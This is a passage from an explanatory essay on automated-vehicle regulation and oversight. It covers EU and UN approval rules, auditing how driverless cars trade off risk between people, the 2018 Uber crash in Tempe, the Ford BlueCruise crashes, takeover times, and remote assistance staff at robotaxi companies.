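*v* is the speed at which the car is closing in, and *β* is its deceleration, which the regulation sets at 6 m/s² for most vehicles. *ρ* is the 0.1 seconds allowed for the car to begin braking, and *τ* is the 0.3 seconds allowed for the brakes to reach full force. At 50 km/h, *T* is 1.41 seconds, in which the car travels about 20 metres. The pedestrian who steps out ten metres ahead in the first example is 0.72 seconds away, so this rule does not require the car to avoid him.

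A separate rule covers pedestrians and cyclists hidden from view. If the car hits one, it must be moving at least 20 km/h slower than it would have been without braking. The car in the first example brakes from 50 to about 20 km/h, so it easily meets this rule.

Under this rule, approaching slowly counts for little. The Waymo car in Santa Monica slowed by roughly 17 km/h, from about 27 to 10 km/h, and would have missed the target. A car that slowed from 50 to 30 km/h would have met the target and hit the girl with nine times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. The comparison is only an illustration, since EU law doesn't apply in California and an authority would test cars in defined scenes. But it suggests that protecting hidden pedestrians depends heavily on the regulation's vaguer requirement that the car should anticipate them.

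When a pedestrian or cyclist crosses too fast for the car to avoid a collision, the car's software may switch from avoiding the collision to mitigating it only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that this makes the occupants and other road users safer. The regulation's example is prioritising braking over another manoeuvre. This resembles the default most of Meder's participants preferred, but it is only an example, and the regulation also lists evasive steering as an emergency response.

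### One death in ten million hours

The regulation also sets an overall safety standard, under which a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk" if the risk to its occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative limit, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them.

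That limit means one death in ten million hours. At an average of 30 km/h, a vehicle would cover 300 million kilometres in that time. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would accumulate 3.65 million hours a year and, at the limit, would kill someone about every 2.7 years. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the limit, the fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take more than eight years. An authority that has to decide before the vehicles go into service must therefore rely on simulations, tests and less serious incidents.

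Even a perfect measurement of the death rate would reveal very little about the trade-off rule. Suppose one death in a hundred results from a real choice between people. A rule that doubled the deaths in those situations would raise the total from 100 to 101.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle doesn't raise the risk overall or in any of the safety-relevant traffic scenarios. In the earlier example, automated cars cut a city's total road deaths but killed more pedestrians. A separate check on scenarios with pedestrians would expose this increase, but a single broad scenario called "urban driving" might hide it. Manufacturers generate some of the scenarios themselves, so an authority has to check how they divided up the traffic as well as their results.

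### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts because countries admit vehicles to their roads differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals under a 1958 agreement. The other text, a global technical regulation that countries turn into national law themselves, also covers countries outside that agreement, including the United States.

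UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent governments a notice giving them six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties do so. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. A UN official gave a date of January 2027 in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, which fits the notice much better.

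Both texts rely on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market, used instead of a single performance figure. The manufacturer starts with a claim, such as "the car poses no unreasonable risk on city streets", and breaks it into smaller claims that it can support. One might be that the car slows enough beside parked vans. The evidence for it could be simulations of pedestrians stepping out at different distances, track tests with dummies to check the simulations, and records from public roads. An assessor can then challenge a specific part of the argument, for instance by asking why no simulated pedestrian was running.

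The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and checking its own work. For this requirement, auditors examine the company rather than the car. After launch, in-service monitoring tests the safety case against experience. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data.

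At the forum's March session, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these three elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. This approach suits automated driving, where a car can face more situations than any fixed list of tests could cover. It also gives the assessor wide discretion, and much of the guidance is still being developed. In the draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission proposed that manufacturers judge the coverage of their tests by operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules, because none of these is sufficient alone. SAE proposed that manufacturers find the root cause of any collision in testing before approval and, if the driving system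 contributed, show how they dealt with the problem.

Neither UN News nor GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the technical regulation, mentions a rule for distributing unavoidable harm. The full texts may still contain one, because a summary can omit a clause. But a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk would not supply such a rule. A manufacturer could leave out whose risk its cars give more weight and still argue convincingly that they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

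During the negotiations, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the new regulation's definition of "other road user". Some delegates asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting. The draft already described how animals might behave on the road in as much detail as it described pedestrians and cyclists. Those descriptions help a car avoid animals but don't determine how much danger to a passenger would be acceptable to save a dog. German law partly answers that question by giving priority to human life.

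China's representative said her country was preparing its own regulation, based on the UN draft but with additional and more detailed provisions. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the UN rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a test for whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The government must publish a statement of safety principles, which should aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer through their use. An authorised company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information they need.

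The standard of a careful and competent driver is useful for deciding how fast a vehicle should pass a school, but much less so in the last second before a crash, because courts and the public would probably forgive such a driver for turning either way. Unlike the German commission's report, the Act does not list characteristics that vehicles must not consider. But the government could amend its safety principles to limit how vehicles distribute risk, which would be quicker than passing another act.

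The United States has no federal rule about whom an automated vehicle may endanger in an unavoidable accident. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can later investigate and order recalls. Most of these standards were written when every car had a driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a project that examined how 81 of them apply to new designs, including automated ones. State laws add conditions. Arizona, for example, requires a driverless car to obey traffic law and reach a reasonably safe state if its driving system fails, but the law doesn't address choices between people.

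This may change, because NHTSA (2026) has asked for comments on the draft UN technical regulation and on how it could relate to future American rules. An NHTSA paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) for an October meeting includes the safety case as a possible topic. American policy could move towards the UN's method without adopting anything like the EU's three points on emergencies. For now, an American manufacturer can lawfully design vehicles to favour their passengers unless a court finds the design defective or negligent.

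### Whether an authority can check the trade-off rule

In the EU, the manufacturer must explain the vehicle's control strategies to the authority, list every input and describe how each one affects the vehicle's behaviour. The manufacturer's safety analysis must cover the decision-making behind emergency manoeuvres. Confidential analyses may stay on the manufacturer's premises, but officials can inspect them there.

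An official could read the weights in a written cost function like the Munich planner's and see whether there was a term for age. With a learned planner, the list of inputs might include only "camera images", which show a person's age, sex and clothing. The network could then respond to age even though no variable had that name.

The wording of the ban makes this harder, because a system may not "provide for" any weighting by personal characteristics, and it is unclear whether that covers a weighting nobody intended. Suppose a network has learned to leave less room for people in wheelchairs because the training data contained few of them. The manufacturer could argue that nobody provided for this, and an official could reply that the system has the weighting whether or not anyone intended it. The official's reading protects people better, but it requires the authority to discover a weighting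 that the manufacturer may not know about.

An authority could test whether a car's planner favors children or adults by running the same simulated emergency twice, swapping the positions of the child and the adult. Across many such scenes, an unbiased planner should hit the child and the adult about equally often. If a biased planner hit the adult in 55% of the scenes, the authority would need about 800 independent scenes for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual significance level. For a bias of one percentage point, it would need almost 20,000. It could run that many on a computer in nearly 20 days at the speed of the Munich simulations, but not on a test track. The car's network would also have to respond to a simulated child as it would to a real one, or the results would apply only to simulated children.

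The EU regulation lets authorities test any requirement in Annex II, so they could ask for such an experiment. But it describes their assessment of the safety concept as "spot checks" on whether the manufacturer's argument is logical and its validation plans are robust. A few well-chosen checks could catch an explicit preference for passengers, but would probably miss a small one that the system had learned.

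Approval also applies to software that will change. A manufacturer could alter the weight on a cyclist's risk in an update, and the change would not appear in a paper file unless somebody revised the file. The regulation requires each recorded event to be linked to the software version that was running, so investigators can identify it. The required records include the start of an emergency, any collision and, as appropriate, the reason for the event. They don't include the paths that the planner rejected or the risks it calculated for them. The recorded times need to be accurate only to within one second, about as long as the emergency with the parked van lasted.

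All of these checks need a standard to compare the car with. With enough simulations, an official can discover whether the planner would hit one person to spare three, but cannot tell whether the car has failed, because the law doesn't specify what it should have done.

### Meaningful human control

People could control the car's choice through such rules even though nobody touches the wheel. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven explain how in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people worried that a human operator might be present without really controlling anything, for example by pressing "approve" every time a light comes on without using any judgment.

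Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions. Under the first, tracking, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Under the second, tracing, its behaviour must be traceable to at least one of its designers or users who understands what the system can do and how it might affect the world. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Neither condition requires anyone to act during the emergency, so a decision made years earlier can satisfy both.

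We can test tracking by changing a morally relevant fact and seeing whether the car's choice changes. If we replace a cyclist with a plastic bin, the car should become much more likely to drive that way. If we replace an adult with a child at equal risk, EU law requires the same choice. The Munich planner gives a full bus the same weight as one cyclist, so it doesn't respond to the number of people inside, which most people would consider relevant. The car also can't tell Kauppinen's misdirected marathon runners from reckless ones, but a human driver probably couldn't in a second either.

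People disagree about some of the reasons a car should track. Some want to save the most lives, while others think that lives must not be offset against each other, so the car will fail to track someone's reasons whether or not it counts people. The definition doesn't settle which reasons the car must follow. A public law could do so for practical purposes, and the German and EU laws have done this for age but not for the number of people.

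Tracing is the harder condition for learned software to meet. In the earlier example, a network learned from human drivers how much room to leave cyclists. The engineer who prepared the data may not have known what gap would result. The manager who declared the car free of unreasonable risk may never have heard of that gap, and the official may have checked something else. All three may have done their jobs without anyone understanding this part of the car's behaviour well enough to answer for it.

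The EU regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for the vehicle's safety throughout its life, even after an authority has accepted the remaining risk. An injured cyclist therefore has a company to hold responsible, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a person who understands what the car does. Naming a manager to take the blame would not satisfy them if she couldn't explain the car's behavior.

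A regulator could come closer to satisfying them by requiring every safety case to include the trade-off rule. For a planner with hand-written rules, this could mean listing the weights and what happens when they change. For a learned planner, it could mean describing measured behaviour, such as the average gap the car leaves for cyclists and what it does when children and adults are swapped in simulated emergencies. A manager with the power to stop the release would sign the statement after questioning the engineers. She would still have to decide whether the car may hit one person to spare three, a question that EU law does not answer and that divided the German commission.

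## What a person at the wheel can do in the last seconds

Where the law leaves a choice open, a person at the wheel who tries to overrule the car in an emergency has to notice that something is wrong, look at the road, understand what is there, decide what to do, and then steer or brake. On the street with the parked van, this could mean hearing a chime, looking up from a phone, seeing both the pedestrian and the cyclist, choosing between them, and moving a foot or a hand.

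### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of takeovers, in which control passes from the car to the driver. On average, drivers took about 2.7 seconds to respond, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Most of the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants expect something to happen.

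Even people who are already steering need time to respond after looking away from the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, leaving about 2.5 seconds before a collision. Drivers who had glanced inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

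At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels about 35 metres in that time. Braking to a stop takes another 12 metres.

| Delay before braking at 50 km/h | Distance covered during the delay | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s (software, as assumed earlier) | 3 m | 15 m |
| 1.5 s | 21 m | 33 m |
| 2.5 s | 35 m | 47 m |
| 10 s | 139 m | 151 m |

With the pedestrian only ten metres away, any of the human drivers in the table would reach him at full speed.

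Takeover studies usually measure the time until the driver's first movement, which doesn't show that the driver has understood the scene. People can brake for something without knowing what it is. Choosing between a pedestrian and a cyclist requires seeing both, so a driver may be quick enough to brake but too slow to make a considered trade-off.

### Why attention fades when the system works

In an experiment, the emergency comes within the hour, but a supervisor on the road may wait months for one. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research on "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a machine less well because it usually works. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, simulated industrial plants, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People get worse at detecting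 failures as the failures become rarer, so improving the software also makes its supervisor less reliable.

Two experiments with short clips of road scenes suggest that people are more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. Wolfe and colleagues put a hazard in half of the clips. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to detect hazards with 80% accuracy, and older viewers needed a little under half a second. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe put hazards in only 1% of scenes, viewers missed 57% of them, according to the NTSB. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed, but the hazards were sudden and obvious in both.

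Crashes that injure someone are rare. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) cites German figures of one such crash per 1.46 million kilometres of driving. At that rate, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would have one every 97 years on average, or half as often in a car that was twice as safe. Hardly any driver would learn from experience that it is worth continuing to watch the road.

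### The crash in Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system still under development. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The street lighting was on, the road was dry, and there was no crossing where Herzberg was walking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

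| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 6 s | The operator looked down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 s | Radar detected Herzberg about 107 metres ahead. The software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 s | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, picked her up. The software now classified her as an unknown object and predicted that it would stay still. |
| 4.2 s | It classified her as a vehicle again. |
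| 3.8 to 2.7 s | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 s | It became a bicycle, which the software soon predicted would travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 s | It became an unknown object, partly in the car's lane. The software planned to pass it on the right. |
| 1.2 s | It became a bicycle directly in the car's path. The plan to go round no longer worked, and the software suppressed braking for one second. |
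| about 1 s | The operator looked up. |
| 0.2 s | The car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 s | The operator turned the wheel. The car was doing 39 mph (63 km/h). |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. But each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving sideways. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a path for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

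Uber's engineers made a separate decision to delay braking because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. The software waited one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. This was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software didn't brake hard to make the impact less severe.

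A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows the combined effect of these limits. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 43 mph. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph. But braking could increase by only 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level. Removing only the one-second delay would have left the impact speed at about 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay, allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s³. With all three changes, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

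Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the standard system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors, but in track tests by a British research centre, the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

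### What an alert operator could not have seen

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. The lower figure accounts for the curve the car had just left, since drivers in a bend don't usually scan the road outside their lane.

That operator would have seen a woman with a bicycle, but not that the software had classified the woman as a vehicle, discarded the record of where she had been a moment earlier and predicted that she would stay out of the way. The tablet in the car showed the route and the car's own movement. No one could have seen the one-second delay before it began, and by then a person had little time to act.

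Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. An operator following that instruction would have given the car some time to brake by itself. If she had waited until two seconds before impact and then needed 1.5 seconds to respond, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph, even with the hardest braking the road allowed. An operator would therefore have had the NTSB's 2 to 4 seconds only if she acted as soon as she saw a pedestrian, without waiting to find out whether the car would slow down.

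Uber's simulation of the crash with its later software supports the view that better design would have helped more than better supervision. In the simulation, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it.

### The company and the court case

The real operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and on her first lap of the route she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

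A camera in the car filmed her, so the company could have discovered what she was doing. Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after a report of a possible violation. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy this way between April 2017 and February 2018, and it dismissed half of them and retrained the rest. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

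Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second person could also have watched the road, and would have made it much harder for the operator to watch television.

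The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

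### Two crashes in hands-free Fords

Owners of some cars now on sale must do a similar job without training. Ford's BlueCruise is a level 2 system that steers and controls speed on certain mapped highways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road, and a camera on the steering column monitors their eyes. In early 2024, three people died when two cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph and neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

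In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped ahead in the middle lane, for reasons the NTSB could not establish. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and at the screen for the other four seconds. The camera system rated him attentive throughout. It warned drivers only after they had looked away continuously for five seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds normally restarted the count. In principle, a driver could look at the road only 4% of the time and never trigger a warning.

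The Honda was in view for about 12 seconds, but it is hard to tell at night whether a distant car is moving. The main clue is that a stationary car appears to grow faster. For a car of width *W* at distance *d*, approached at speed *v*, the angle it fills grows at a rate of about

*Wv*/*d*²

Suppose a driver notices this growth once it reaches 0.003 radians per second. For a car 1.75 metres wide, approached at 75 mph, that happens about 140 metres away, or 4.2 seconds before impact. Braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes 70 of those metres, which leaves about 2 seconds to respond. An attentive driver could respond in that time, and the driver of a car ahead of the Ford did avoid the Honda by changing lanes. A driver who looks up only for fractions of a second is very unlikely to notice the growth.

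The Ford's cruise control was also designed to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. Ford, like Uber, worried that the car would otherwise brake for things that weren't hazards, such as signs and bridges. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it didn't mention the speed threshold. A driver who had watched the car slow down for stopped traffic in town could reasonably have expected it to do the same on the highway.

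In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A photograph from the monitoring camera shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. The system could not distinguish looking at a phone held there from looking at the road, and recorded her as looking ahead for the last five seconds. With a clear view, she could have seen the stopped cars for at least 5 seconds at her speed and 7.9 seconds at the limit, but a car ahead may have blocked her view until it swerved away. That car missed the stopped cars but went out of control and hit the barriers.

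Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case had no trial date. The television station KTVZ reported that Ford emphasised that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was about how Ford had designed the system to work. The NTSB asked Ford to detect repeated short distractions, to distinguish a phone from the road, and to keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is driving. The journalist David Shepardson reported that Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously and that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

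### Ten seconds' notice under UN Regulation No. 157

Level 3 systems are supposed to avoid this problem by telling the driver when to start paying attention. UN Regulation No. 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping on motorways, requires the car to request a takeover and keep driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts bringing itself to a stop, except in cases such as a severe fault. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, but the slowest drivers took longer. In that time, a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h, the original speed limit for these systems, and 361 metres at 130 km/h, the maximum since 2023.

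Such notice doesn't help when someone runs into the road, so the regulation requires the car to carry out the emergency manoeuvre itself if a collision is imminent. At level 3, then, no one supervises the trade-off rule in the situations it was written for, even though a licensed driver is at the wheel.

Few drivers have experienced such a takeover request because level 3 cars are still rare. Mercedes-Benz obtained the first approval under the regulation in December 2021, for a system limited to motorways and speeds up to 60 km/h. According to Newsday, no fully autonomous cars are on sale to the public in the United States. Most people who take their hands off the wheel of their own car are using a level 2 system, with no guarantee of a warning.

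### When a duty to intervene is fair

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think the law may require users of automated cars to watch the road, and hold them responsible if they fail to intervene, as long as this prevents accidents. If automated cars cut accidents by 15% and watchful users would lower the death rate by another 15%, users ought to watch, even though they would lose much of the benefit of owning such a car. They couldn't sleep on the way home or send the car off to park, and people with disabilities that prevent them from driving couldn't use it alone. The duty would cover only dangers that a user could reasonably foresee and react to in time.

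Their objection applies once the cars drive at least as safely as people do. Dangers then become rare and hard to predict, and users may cause accidents by overriding a car that was about to do the right thing. If people typically can't react fast enough or concentrate for long enough, a court that blames a user for someone's death says something false about him. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin draw on the legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who argue that a conviction publicly labels a person a wrongdoer, so the state must make sure the label is accurate. Blaming someone who never had a real chance to prevent the death is a form of defamation, and it is worse when the state does it.

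This seems right, but "a real chance" can refer to people in general or to one person on one evening. The operator in Tempe could have seen Herzberg in time, although people in general are poor at monitoring reliable machines. The NTSB described the operator's behaviour as both deliberate distraction and a typical effect of complacency. The word "attention" combines two duties. The first is to refrain from watching television at the wheel, which almost anyone can do. The second is to spend hours looking for a danger that never comes, which hardly anyone can do without their mind wandering. The law can fairly punish a breach of the first duty even though few people can fulfil the second.

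Even if a duty to intervene reduces accidents, it isn't fair to blame the user for every crash. Suppose watchful users could prevent three of every ten crashes. The duty would be worth having for those three, but a user who failed to intervene in the other seven would have done nothing wrong. To tell which kind of crash it was dealing with, a court would need to know when the hazard became visible and what warning the car gave.

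### Interventions that prevented a crash

Safety drivers prevent some crashes. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall, Daniel and colleagues examined about 6.1 million miles of automated driving in Arizona, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. They simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over and concluded that 29 of the interventions had prevented a collision or other contact. Another 18 contacts actually occurred. If the simulations are accurate, the operators prevented about 60% of the contacts that would otherwise have happened.

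The result depends on Waymo's own simulations, and it concerns trained employees whose job was to watch the road. It amounts to one useful intervention per 210,000 miles, a distance that would take an ordinary driver many years to cover. So it supports professional supervision during testing, but provides little evidence about what car owners would do.

Operators of Uber's test cars also intervened with some success. About 19 minutes before the crash in Tempe, the same operator took control three seconds after an alert that the system was switching itself off. She may well have been distracted, but three seconds was enough because nothing was in the way. Another time, a vehicle came towards an Uber test car in the test car's lane, and the operator steered away from it and hit a parked car. That operator made a trade-off in an emergency, and probably a good one, but the danger was easy to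 recognise and the operator didn't need to know what the software was planning.

To overrule the car's choice between two people, a supervisor has to find out which one it is about to steer into, disagree, and act before it does. In Tempe, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass Herzberg on the right, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Even if the tablet had displayed the plan, the operator would have had less time to judge it than drivers in a simulator need to respond to an obvious hazard.

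## What remote staff can do for a driverless car

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to overrule it, but its operator usually has remote staff. In remote assistance, staff help while the automated driving system (ADS) continues to drive. In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes from a desk. Monitoring means watching vehicles for signs of trouble, whether or not they have requested help.

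In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven American operators to ask what their remote staff do. Most ruled out remote driving. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora built its driverless trucks so that nobody outside can steer, brake or accelerate them. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to its letter, staff can take control of a robotaxi only at 2 mph or less, and then drive it at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training.

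Companies also differ on monitoring. Zoox's staff monitor its fleet but give guidance only on request. Waymo's agents wait in a pool for requests and don't watch particular cars. This avoids the problem of fading attention, but an agent first sees the scene when the request arrives, and usually moves on to another car within seconds.

### One request from start to finish

Motional's letter gives the example of a robotaxi that meets unusual traffic controls where passengers get in and out. The software detects that it can't determine how to proceed, brings the car to a safe stop and sends a remote agent a request with a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can view data from the car's outside cameras and sensors, then approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. The software then checks the surroundings again and carries out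 the manoeuvre only if the path is clear.

Waymo's process is similar, except that the car may keep moving while it waits. Its system sends each request to an agent certified for that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean. On average, the answer arrives in "a matter of seconds", but the software has usually resolved the question by then. The software can also reject an agent's suggestion or wait before following it. In a video that Waymo cites, a car waits before taking an agent's suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

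### Delay, location and staffing

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the replies, adds figures from later correspondence. The delays below cover one-way transmission over the network and exclude the time a person takes to answer.

| Company | One-way network delay | Where the staff work |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | median about 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines |
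| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Ann Arbor, Michigan |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Las Vegas |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States |
| Zoox | at worst 333 ms | United States |
| Tesla | not given | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Aurora | not given | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh |

Waymo is the only one of the seven with staff overseas, a practice it disclosed at a Senate hearing that February. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports about 70 Waymo agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars. Waymo keeps its actual ratio confidential, and each agent would cover fewer cars if some were parked.

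That ratio is a poor guide to how much help the cars need. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each request occupied an agent for 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or about one for every three miles driven. The true rate could be anywhere below that. All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles receive help. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but this doesn't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

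Staffing matters most when many cars need help at once. Suppose a power cut switches off a city's traffic lights and 500 cars request help at the same moment. With 70 free agents and 30 seconds per request, the last car would wait about three and a half minutes. Zoox says it watches how busy its staff are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary.

### Before, during and after an emergency

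Suppose a car sent a request the instant a pedestrian stepped out, one second before impact. If the reply took as long as the request, Waymo's median network delays would use up 0.3 seconds for an agent in the United States and 0.5 seconds for one in the Philippines. That would leave 0.5 to 0.7 seconds to find an agent and for the agent to understand the scene, choose and respond. Even people at the wheel usually need longer than that after glancing away from the road.

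Waymo accepts this in its letter, which states that requests for remote assistance are not meant to help with collision avoidance. EU law makes a similar distinction. The European Commission classes braking for an emerging hazard as an operational function, which works over milliseconds, and overtaking or choosing a lane as a tactical function, which works over seconds. Remote assistance can help only with the slower, tactical decisions.

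Markey's office warns that the network delay could decide between "a tragic outcome and a safe maneuver", and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This is a good reason to worry about remote driving at speed, but a weaker objection to remote assistance, for which the office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay. The extra tenth of a second to reach the Philippines is small compared with the seconds a person needs to answer, so even with a faster network, an assistant could not choose in time between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a cyclist.

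Remote staff can do more before an emergency than during one. If a lane is closed or firefighters are working ahead, an agent can recognise what is happening and suggest another path while the car is stationary. Motional's agents can also direct a vehicle to stop while they assess the scene, but the order takes time to arrive. If the whole exchange takes five seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres before it begins to respond. When the connection fails, the companies rely on the software to stop the vehicle safely.

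Human judgment is more useful after a collision, when seconds matter less. Waymo's Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with passengers and police, arranges towing and collects the data for crash reports. Deciding when to move the car, as an agent did after the Santa Monica collision, affects safety because a person may be lying under or beside it. Waymo's system is meant to alert staff about a tenth of a second after a collision so that they can confirm it, but the car will pull over whether or not they do.

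### The school bus in Austin

Remote assistance can also go wrong when there is plenty of time. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on such a case. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required traffic in both directions to stop.

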